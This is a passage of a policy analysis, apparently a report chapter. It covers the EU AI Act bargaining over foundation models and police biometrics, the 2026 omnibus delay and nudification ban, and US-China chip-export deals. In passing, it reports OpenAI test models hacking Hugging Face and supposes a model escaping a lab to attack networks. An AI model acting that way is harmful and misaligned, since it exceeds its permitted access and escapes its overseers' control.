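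In its June 2023 version, Parliament put duties for foundation models into the law itself. Every developer of these models, including those that gave them away, would have had to test them and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. The version that the member states' governments had adopted six months earlier covered finished AI systems rather than the models underneath, and left the detailed requirements for the Commission to write later.

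In October the Spanish presidency sketched a compromise in a note to ambassadors, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The compromise included stricter duties for very capable models and for widely used systems built on them. Outside testers vetted by a new EU office would have regularly attacked the widely used systems to find weaknesses. The office would have been able to suspend a model as a last resort.

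On 10 November France and Germany asked for this approach to models to be withdrawn, and Parliament's team reportedly ended the meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, said that when he left the room he would have given the Act at most a 10 per cent chance, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. By the following Wednesday he had raised that to 50 per cent.

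France, Germany and Italy then set out their alternative in a joint paper. They opposed putting "untested norms" for foundation models into law and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as Table.Media's *Berlin, Paris and Rome only want self-commitment for foundation models* (2023) reported. Developers would have published information about each model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies. The three governments also wanted to give companies some leeway on sanctions, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*.

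Their main argument was that the Act was supposed to regulate uses of AI, not the technology. The same model can write birthday poems or screen job applicants, and only the second use can keep someone from getting a job. This is a good argument about discrimination, but it is much weaker for a model that can help somebody build a weapon, because that danger is present in every product that uses the model, and a small company building such a product can't remove it.

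The three governments also had companies to protect. Luca Bertuzzi, who covered the talks for the news site Euractiv, named France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha in an interview, *Europe Advances Its AI Act* (Hendrix, 2023). One of Mistral's co-founders was a former French minister with direct access to President Macron. Bertuzzi thought this was a more powerful form of lobbying than any available to the big American companies, because their opposition to a rule tended to unite politicians in favour of it.

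The other dispute was chiefly about live biometric identification, in which software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of wanted people. The Commission had proposed to ban police from using it in public places, except to find victims of crime, prevent imminent threats and find suspects in 32 kinds of offence. The governments wanted broader exceptions and wanted national security left out of the Act. Parliament deleted every exception and added bans on predicting who will commit crimes, on sorting people by traits such as religion or sexual orientation, and on software that claims to read the emotions of suspects, migrants, workers or students. Benifei told the IAPP conference that Parliament "can't concede too much on law enforcement".

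### What the negotiators agreed

The talks began at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December and ran for 22 hours, in which the negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models. They came back on Friday morning and spent the day on bans, policing and national security, finishing shortly before midnight. Agence Europe judged that Parliament had prevailed in the first session and the Council in the second.

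The table compares Parliament's opening position, the presidency's drafts from the two weeks before the talks, and the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Issue | Parliament, June 2023 | Presidency, late November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models have to reduce risks | All foundation models | Those with systemic risk | Those with systemic risk |
| Training computation above which the law presumes systemic risk | None | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
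| Testing | All foundation models | Evaluation of all general-purpose models | Evaluation and adversarial testing of models with systemic risk |
| Open-source models | Same duties as others | Governments asked whether to exempt those without systemic risk | Exempt from some duties unless they pose systemic risk |
| Live biometric identification by police | Banned | Allowed for three purposes | Allowed for three purposes |
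| Emotion recognition | Banned in policing, border control, work and education | Banned in work and education | Banned in work and education |
| Sorting people by sensitive traits | Banned, except for approved therapy | Banned for some traits, unless linked to a crime | Banned, with an exception for police |
| National security | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |

The Act puts general-purpose models in two tiers. All developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. Developers of models with systemic risk, roughly those capable enough to do widespread harm, must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft and evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave).

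Parliament kept binding rules but gave up much of their scope, since its own version would have required every developer to reduce risks. It did better on the computing threshold. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4, the best-known model of the time, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The presidency's proposed threshold would have excluded it, but the final one includes it. American frontier laws still use 10^26. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold is harmless, and the Commission can designate one below it. The Commission can also change the threshold in either direction, unlike the American government under the FRONTIER Act.

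The exemption for open-source models helps companies that publish their models, as Mistral did, but it does not cover models with systemic risk. Mistral's rivals could reasonably call the exemption a concession to one company, but it also helps university researchers and hobbyists, who could not handle much paperwork.

The list of crimes for which police may use live identification to search for a suspect shows the bargaining over policing quite precisely. The presidency, which negotiated for the governments, cut the Commission's 32 kinds of crime to 16 in its October note and to 13 in the Council of the European Union's note of 24 November. During the December talks the Council tabled a list of 19, which Henning published in full in *The Member States' Wish List*. The final Act lists 16 and leaves out computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods, which were among the Council's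 additions. Parliament had started from none but ended up with more than the 13 in the November note.

Police who use live identification must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and obtain authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours, rather than the 48 hours the Council's text had allowed. Each country also needs its own law permitting the practice. No EU law had previously set such conditions specifically for this technology.

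The national security exemption has fewer limits. The EU treaties already leave national security to the member states, but Bertuzzi thought the Act's exemption was much broader. He pointed out that national courts would interpret it, with less of a role for the EU's Court of Justice. The exemption also covers military and defence contractors. Police and migration authorities must register their high-risk systems, but in a section of the EU database that the public can't see.

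Amnesty International said that the EU had approved "dystopian digital surveillance" in its 27 countries, and the consumer organisation BEUC called the result "underwhelming", according to ANSA's *EU reaches historic agreement for world's first AI rules* (2023). Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, told Henning that it remained to be seen how the provisions would work in practice. DigitalEurope, which represents technology companies, complained that firms would have to spend money on lawyers instead of AI engineers. The groups that cared about limits on police mostly said little about tests of GPT-4, and vice versa. None of them seems to have thought that gaining one justified weakening the other.

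### Whether Parliament traded one for the other

The best evidence for a trade comes from Tudorache, who told IAPP in November that the disputes over policing, models and governance were "interlinked" and that the negotiators had to settle them in parallel. The result also looks like a trade, since each side got its way in one session.

But the presidency's notes don't offer one for the other, although they explicitly propose other exchanges. Parliament wanted a judge to approve any use of a high-risk system that had skipped its safety assessment on grounds of public security. In its note of 24 November, the presidency rejected this and proposed to give the Commission a check on such approvals "in exchange". It also proposed turning several of the bans Parliament wanted into high-risk categories, which allow a practice under certain conditions. And it told governments that they would have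 to accept assessments of the effect on fundamental rights to get an overall deal, because Parliament linked these to the bans and police exceptions. All of these exchanges concern policing or closely related rules. The notes were written before the December talks, so they can't rule out an offer made during them.

The Council of the European Union's note of 28 November does not fit easily with the usual account, because in it the presidency had already proposed binding duties for models with systemic risk, including risk reduction and incident reporting. A concession on policing in December therefore can't have secured the principle of binding rules from the governments' negotiator. At most it secured the lower threshold, adversarial testing and a few smaller additions, and perhaps the consent of governments that still disliked the draft. That consent may have mattered a lot. Table.Media's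 *Dispute over foundation models and GPAI before the trilogue* reported that France still opposed tough rules just before the talks, though Germany and Italy were somewhat more flexible. France also wanted a free hand on national security, so it is the government most likely to have accepted tougher rules on models in return, though it has not publicly said that it did.

The order of the sessions is consistent with a trade but does not prove one. Parliament had secured its rules for models by Thursday, but nothing was final, so the governments could still threaten on Friday to withdraw their agreement. Carrying out that threat would have risked delaying a deal that Spain wanted before its presidency ended on 31 December and that all sides wanted before the European elections of June 2024.

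Parliament's negotiators also disagreed about policing. According to Euractiv's reporting, which Henning summarises, Tudorache supported the Council's text on bans and police exceptions, at least for a time. So did Iratxe García Pérez, the Spanish leader of the Social Democrats in Parliament, whose party governed in Madrid and wanted a successful Council presidency. Benifei opposed it, and the team eventually agreed on a list of counter-demands. The centre-right group had tried in June to add exceptions to the ban on live identification, so a large part of Parliament had never wanted a complete ban. Parliament might well have given way on policing even if the Act had contained nothing about models.

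Most likely, the negotiators made two separate compromises under one deadline, and each side agreed to settle the first partly because it expected to settle the second. This is a weaker link than logrolling, and Benifei cared too much about limiting police surveillance to trade those limits away easily. If there was a trade, the people who lost most were those whom police will identify or misidentify on camera, and they gain little from tests of frontier models that they would not have gained without the trade.

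Governments kept bargaining after they reached a political deal. Officials spent weeks turning the deal into legal text, and some governments tried informally to influence it, according to a Euractiv article carried by cur.at. Table.Media's *The hard-fought compromise is in danger* (2024) reported that Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who had helped to negotiate for Parliament, complained in January that the text on biometric recognition no longer matched the agreement in crucial points. The ban on sorting people by sensitive traits may be an example. Early reports called it a victory for Parliament, but in the final text it does not cover police who label or categorise lawfully acquired biometric data. Briganti's *EU countries reach agreement on AI* (2024) reported that France led the discontent with the rules for models. All 27 ambassadors nevertheless approved the Act on 2 February 2024.

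### The code of practice

The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art, but the negotiators left the description of those methods to a code of practice. Benifei had suggested in November that they let the new AI Office, which is part of the Commission, work out more of the details later. Leaving the methods out of the Act saved time, and nobody in 2023 could have written a test for dangerous capabilities that would still be useful in 2026. It also meant that the rules would depend on a second negotiation, in which Parliament had no vote.

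The code gave France, Germany and Italy the instrument they had asked for, but it supplements the law rather than replacing it. Until the EU publishes a formal technical standard, a developer can follow the code to show that it complies with the law. A developer that refuses must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. Early reports that called the code voluntary were misleading, because developers can choose whether to sign it but must meet their legal duties either way.

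Independent experts wrote the code, with comments from companies, governments and campaigners. In March 2025 several of the Act's negotiators, including Benifei, protested in a letter that a draft would let developers treat some risks, such as those to elections and fundamental rights, as optional. Marietje Schaake, a former member of Parliament who was helping to write the code, told Fortune (2025) that the drafters would discuss the letter's suggestions with everyone involved.

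The Commission published the finished code on 10 July 2025, two months after the date the Act had set and three weeks before the duties began. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers, while its chapter on safety and security applies only to those with systemic-risk models. The safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for other risks, which the code does not specify in advance, so the March critics got part of what they wanted.

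The code's safety chapter is stricter than the Act in some ways. A signatory must report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model, within five. It must give the AI Office a report on each model's risks by the time it releases the model. It must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. The presidency had proposed outside testers in October 2023 and dropped them from its draft by the end of November. The code brought them back in a weaker form, so in this case deferring the detail to the code helped the safeguard.

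By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the code. Mistral signed too, although it was the company France had most wanted to protect from the rules. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer had signed. Meta and the Chinese companies must still meet the Act's requirements if they offer their models in the EU, but the Commission has to assess each company's methods individually.

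### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking the duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York can fine a developer at most $3 million under the RAISE Act.

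According to Slaughter and May's *EU agree simplification of AI rules*, the 2026 amendment delayed other parts of the Act but not these powers, and it gave the AI Office more to supervise, including some systems built on their developers' own models.

The weakest point in the law may be a phrase that was already in the presidency's draft of November 2023. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. This exclusion, which looked in 2023 like a sensible protection for laboratories, may also cover models that developers use only in-house and those still in testing, as the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face were. Signatories to the code are asked to consider risks throughout a model's life, including before release. If a developer disputes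 that, the Commission will have to persuade a court that the law applies to a model that is not on the European market.

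## The EU's 2026 delay of high-risk rules and ban on nudification apps

The EU began amending the AI Act before most of it had taken effect. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which would postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems and reduce paperwork for companies. The proposal did not cover nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The final law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, also banned those apps.

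### What the omnibus changed

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk mainly because of its use. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants, marking exams, deciding who gets essential services, and helping police and border guards. AI safety components in some regulated products, such as medical devices, also count as high-risk. Regardless of how capable the underlying model is, developers of these systems must manage the risks, check their data for bias, keep records, let people oversee the system, and make it reasonably accurate and secure.

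The high-risk rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for systems on the list and a year later for products. The omnibus moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. The Commission's draft would have let it start the duties earlier if technical standards were ready, with the two new dates as the latest possible start dates, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament and the Council both preferred fixed dates.

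Companies can plan around a fixed date. A fixed date also removes an incentive for industry experts, who do much of the work of writing European standards, to work slowly. Under the Commission's draft, they could have delayed the duties that way. The drawback is that the duties can't start early even if the standards are finished next spring.

| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Parliament, March 2026 | Law, July 2026 |
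|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for listed high-risk systems | When standards are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products | When standards are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Products that other EU safety laws cover | No general exemption | Lighter AI Act duties | Machinery moves to its own safety law |
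| Register of listed systems that their developers consider low-risk | Abolished | Kept | Kept, with a shorter form |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | By February 2027 | By 2 November 2026 | By 2 December 2026 |
| Nudification apps | No ban | Banned | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

A developer whose system is on the high-risk list can decide for itself that the system poses no significant risk, and so avoid the high-risk duties. Without an entry in the public register, outsiders would have no easy way to find out. According to Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Council and Parliament both restored the registration requirement.

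Other changes weaken the Act permanently. Under the final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI is a safety component only if it could endanger people or property. Features that only assist the user or improve performance will not automatically count. Companies that build or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now only have to take measures to support their staff's learning. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028. People who work near robots will lose little if the Commission does this well, but it has missed deadlines under the Act before.

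### Where the ban came from

In late December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature to Grok, its chatbot built into the social network X. Within days people were using it to undress women and girls in photographs. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) cites AI Forensics' estimate of at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January. Eunews cites the Centre for Countering Digital Hate's figure of 3 million in eleven days, or about 270,000 a day, so the two groups can't have been counting the same thing.

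The Commission called the images "clearly illegal", but in March it confirmed that EU law did not ban AI systems capable of producing sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material.

Several people have claimed credit for the ban. On 15 January, 57 members of Parliament, from the centre-right to the far left, asked the Commission to ban nudity apps under the AI Act. MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) notes that the Commission had missed its first yearly review of the Act's list of banned practices, due the previous August. In a Council working document dated 11 February, France and Spain proposed adding a ban to the omnibus, according to Agence Europe's *France and Spain want to amend AI Act to explicitly ban AI*.

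Parliament's lead negotiators were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal group. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* quotes McNamara as since saying, "I made sure this issue was brought into the AI Act Omnibus". But Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps* reported that the lead negotiators' first draft contained no ban. Greens/EFA's *AI ‘nudifier ban’ will protect women and children in EU* describes the ban as the Greens' own amendment and complains that they "had to push hard against Conservatives". These accounts can all be partly true, but France and Spain probably deserve the most credit for getting the ban into the law, since Parliament's negotiators added one only after the Council had.

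### What the ban was traded for

The ban was a response to the scandal. The Commission had proposed the delay a month before Grok got its new feature, when nobody was asking for a ban in return. Once the scandal broke, the omnibus was a good way for supporters of the ban to pass it. The original duties for high-risk systems would begin on 2 August 2026 unless the omnibus was in force by then, so everyone who wanted the delay needed a law quickly.

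Finland opposed adding new prohibitions because of that deadline, warning in written comments compiled by the Council of the EU (2026) that they would complicate the law and push its adoption closer to August. France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the law unless it included a ban, and on 10 March the governments added one to their draft position, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position*. The four represented about 46 per cent of the EU's population, more than enough to block a law, but blocking also takes at least four governments, so Slovakia's support was essential despite its small size.

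Germany probably would not have carried out the threat, since its manufacturers would have been among the main losers if the delay had failed. But the other governments had little reason to test it. Finland's objection was to the time a ban would take, and few politicians wanted to be seen defending nudification apps.

In Parliament the exchange was more explicit. *EU lawmakers float AI Act deal on sectoral interplay, sexual deepfakes ban* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described a possible package in which the centre-left would accept lighter rules for industrial AI and the centre-right would accept the ban. Members reached a deal along those lines on 11 March. The postponement doesn't seem to have been part of the trade, since the Council and Parliament's main negotiators already agreed on the new dates.

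The centre-left may have conceded more than it needed to for the ban. Some centre-right members had signed the January letter, and it would have been hard for the rest to vote against a ban in public. The Democrats were in the same position on the Kids Online Safety Act, which they had reason to think could pass without a trade. But a separate European ban would have needed a new Commission proposal and new negotiations, which could have taken years, while the omnibus took eight months.

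Parliament adopted its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Two rounds of talks with the governments failed before the two sides agreed in early May. Much of the argument was about which industrial products to exempt. Linklaters' *Omnibus agreement* reports that negotiators considered exempting medical devices, toys and machinery, but exempted only machinery. Supporters of the ban therefore kept what they wanted and gave up less than they had offered in March. McNamara described the result as "a limited change on machinery products" and an "outright ban" on the apps.

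The final vote in June was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The totals don't show whether the extra abstainers thought the machinery exemption went too far or not far enough.

### Reasons for the delay

The best argument for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The Act requires, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. Without the standard, a small firm selling exam-marking software has to guess what level is appropriate or pay a consultant for an estimate. Many governments also hadn't set up the authorities meant to enforce the rules. Postponement was a reasonable response, but it rewards the institutions that were late. The law's recitals, which explain its purpose but aren't binding, ask the Commission to have the standards and guidance ready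 in due time.

Supporters also cited cost and competitiveness. Kokalari told Parliament that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" to make it easier to build technology companies in Europe. The Greens called the omnibus deregulation under the pretext of cutting red tape. Kim van Sparrentak, one of their negotiators, made a better argument, that the proposed product exemptions would complicate compliance by replacing one standard for high-risk AI with a dozen sectoral ones. Before the Commission published its proposals, more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions had attacked the wider digital package, which also covered privacy law, as a historic rollback of digital rights.

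American trade pressure probably had some influence, but how much is unclear. In August 2025 the EU and the United States promised in a joint trade statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". In November, a few days after the Commission published the omnibus, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick suggested in Brussels that the EU could get relief from American tariffs on steel and aluminium if it eased its digital rules. This was an open attempt at issue linkage, though American complaints had focused more on the EU's online platform laws than on the AI Act.

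The contents of the omnibus are evidence against a decisive American role. The largest American AI companies had most to fear from the rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers did not postpone the Commission's power to enforce those rules. The machinery exemption helps European manufacturers, and the ban was a response to an American company's product. Washington's complaints may have encouraged officials who already wanted a delay, and Lutnick's offer may have made them more reluctant to abandon it. But European manufacturers and late standards are enough to explain most of what happened.

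### What a fixed delay does to a safeguard

Delaying the high-risk rules left them much more likely to take effect than repealing them would have. Supporters would have needed a new Commission proposal and majorities in Parliament and the Council to restore repealed rules, whereas opponents now need the same to stop the rules from starting. Both new start dates fall before the next European elections in 2029, so the present Parliament would have to approve any further delay.

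The EU has now shown that it will delay the high-risk rules if companies and governments are not ready. A company that expects another delay has less reason to prepare, and if enough companies put off preparing, they will be able to say truthfully in 2027 that industry is not ready.

The delay also has a lasting effect because it lets more systems qualify for the exemption for older systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin doesn't have to meet them unless its developer significantly changes the design. The omnibus clarifies that this exemption covers every later unit of the same type and model, even one sold years afterwards. For example, a hiring program that goes on sale in June 2027 would have had to comply from its first day under the original dates. Now its developer can keep selling it without complying until it makes a significant change. If that happens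 in 2030, the 16-month delay will have exempted the program for about three years.

A machine or a medical device can stay the same for a decade, but developers update software often, so many programs will lose the exemption sooner. Developers will have an incentive, though, to argue that their changes are minor. The 2024 Act did limit the exemption for systems meant for public authorities, which had to comply by August 2030 whatever their age.

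The people who lose from the delay are hard to organise. An applicant rejected by a biased program in 2027 will probably never learn why, let alone that the original timetable would have required the developer to check for bias. Victims of nudification apps usually find out what happened to them, and voters readily understand the harm. Politicians therefore had more to gain from protecting these victims, though that doesn't make the protection less worthwhile.

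### The ban in force

The ban is a stronger safeguard than its name suggests. It covers apps intended to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and any other AI system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material if its provider has not taken adequate precautions. The recitals suggest training models to refuse, filtering output and monitoring for abuse, and providers must also correct weaknesses that users exploit. General image generators therefore have to meet a safety standard based largely on results. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is more than twice the maximum for developers of frontier models.

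Lawmakers wrote the ban on nudification apps in a few months and gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply. They did not need to wait for a technical standard, partly because a fake nude is much easier to recognise than an unfair hiring program. But the shortage of enforcers, which was one of their reasons for postponing the high-risk duties, also affects the ban.

On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online, according to research for the Greens cited in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over 6 million of them from the EU. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green who has been targeted by deepfakes, compared the ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". One day is too short to judge the ban, but her complaint about enforcement is fair.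 The Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep the apps off their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Going through these companies may work faster than pursuing each site, since app stores are often the main way people find these apps.

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban together. In late November, 81 members of Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Belgium's digital minister had backed the ban in the Council. Her government has chosen a regulator and set aside money for it, but the Belgian parliament has not scheduled a vote on the law that would give the regulator its powers.

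## Chip exports, trade and AI talks between the United States and China

Howard Lutnick suggested in Brussels that Europe might win tariff relief by easing its digital rules. With China, the Trump administration has instead offered to relax its own country's export controls on AI chips. The Biden administration introduced these controls in October 2022 to stop China from using the chips to build better weapons. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, said in 2023 that the United States did not negotiate over national security, but it has done so several times since 2025.

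A president can trade chip controls far more easily than Congress can trade AI bills, because he doesn't need anyone else's vote and no senator can move to strike the result. The Commerce Department decides which exports need a licence, and it can block exports of a chip by writing to the company that makes it.

### The H20 and a share of the revenue

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers, with performance just low enough to escape Biden's limits. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told the company it would need a licence to sell the chip in China, citing the risk that H20s would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement amounted to a ban, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion.

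The same month, in response to Trump's tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors and missiles. By May, Ford had briefly stopped work at a Chicago factory because it couldn't get magnets. The two governments negotiated in Geneva and London, and in July Nvidia announced that Washington would license the H20 again.

American officials said openly that they had linked H20 exports to rare earths, but only after the decision to lift the ban. Lutnick told Reuters that "we put that in the trade deal with the magnets", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a negotiating chip. Beijing's public statements, however, treated the decision as Washington's own choice. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had also been lobbying Trump to lift the ban, so rare earths may not have been the only reason.

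In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from these chips in China. Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent. The deal was between the government and two companies, and China gave nothing in return. It also looked legally weak, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids charging fees for licence applications. There was also little revenue to share, as Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about supposed security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, so the government's share would be about $7.5 million.

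### The rare earths truce

At the end of September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on its restricted list. Previously, a listed Chinese company could buy American technology through an unlisted subsidiary. On 9 October China announced much broader controls on rare earths, which would have applied worldwide.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea three weeks later and suspended both. Under the terms in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), China also promised to buy soybeans, end its retaliatory tariffs and restrict chemicals used to make fentanyl, while the United States cut its tariffs by 10 percentage points and suspended the ownership rule for a year. The list does not include AI chips, but it is the best-documented link between technology controls and trade because the White House published both countries' commitments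 together.

Suspending a control for one year is a fairly safe concession, since either government can restore its rule if the other cheats. Selling chips is riskier for the United States because it can't take them back after delivery.

### H200 licences

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse H200 licences and began considering each application on its merits. According to Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, the conditions included outside testing, checks on customers and a cap on the volume sold to China at half of what the company sells in the United States.

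The US government's share rose to 25 per cent, and officials found a more secure way to collect it. Nvidia's supplier makes the chips in Taiwan, so the United States can charge an import duty when they pass through on their way to China (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

Neither government has said that China gave anything in return for access to the H200. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, notes that Trump's decision to allow the sales followed both his summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Huang. This timing is consistent with either a reward for the truce or a favour to Nvidia.

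Beijing then restricted imports of the chip. The Commerce Department approved sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, but in July an official told Congress that exports had been "minimal" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Sales then rose, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October. The duty would have raised about $600 million if it applied to the full price. In November, though, about 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

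### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing meeting covers Boeing aircraft, beef, rare earths and a new Board of Trade, but not AI or chips. The Commerce Department nevertheless granted H200 licences that month. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported that Bessent, when asked about the approvals, said he had known nothing about them and that such decisions belonged to Commerce. If that is true, the licences can hardly have been part of a deal he helped to negotiate. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that officials opposed to a closer relationship with China had worked to undercut the summit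 in the weeks before it.

The September fact sheet covered both AI and trade. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) lists a dialogue on AI, a channel for reporting AI incidents, lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of American coal. Nobody said that any of these was offered in exchange for another, but the AI discussions took place during that month's trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), so the negotiators could easily have weighed AI and trade together.

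In November Washington tightened its controls instead. Chinese companies had been using advanced American chips they couldn't import by renting them in other countries' data centres. On 15 November, four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department released a rule against this. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Exporters will also need licences to ship to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). The Journal's reporters inferred that the scandal over Huang's relationship with a woman suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence partly explained the timing, but this is not an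 official reason.

China threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). The first suspension lasted a year, while the extension lasts only two months, to 27 January. The trade truce expires on 10 January, so Beijing will probably know what Washington has done about the truce before it has to decide whether to extend the suspension again.

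| Date | What Washington gave | What China gave | Who linked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | H20 licences | Rare earth shipments | American officials, afterwards |
| November 2025 | Lower tariffs and a year without the ownership rule | A suspension of its new rare earth controls, and soybean purchases | The White House, in one published list |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Nothing announced | Reporters, from the timing |
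| May 2026 | H200 licences, outside the announced deal | Promises on rare earths, aircraft and farm goods | Nobody officially |
| September 2026 | Lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods | The same, and coal purchases | Nobody, though the AI dialogue was announced alongside them |
| November 2026 | Nothing on chips, and a stricter rule | Two more months of mineral exports | Analysts, who tied the extension to the truce |

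### What the two governments have agreed on AI risk

Bessent said in May that the two countries were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. That round of talks produced no signed agreement, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

The September agreement, which both governments have confirmed, is the main result so far. The Chinese version, carried by Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), provides for a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Trump's trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the summit produced "no specific new AI developments", according to Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026). Trump said he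 would leave AI regulation where it was, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

Bessent was more ambitious in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in charge of the technology. China's official account of the Shenzhen meeting included a pledge of more cooperation on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

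If a model escaped from an American laboratory and began attacking Chinese networks, a prompt warning through an incident channel might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. But as of mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government has announced any obligation to test models or report particular kinds of accident. Nor have they said that trade concessions would lapse if one side hid an incident, so the trade deal does not give the channel the pooled enforcement that makes some linked treaties work.

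### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

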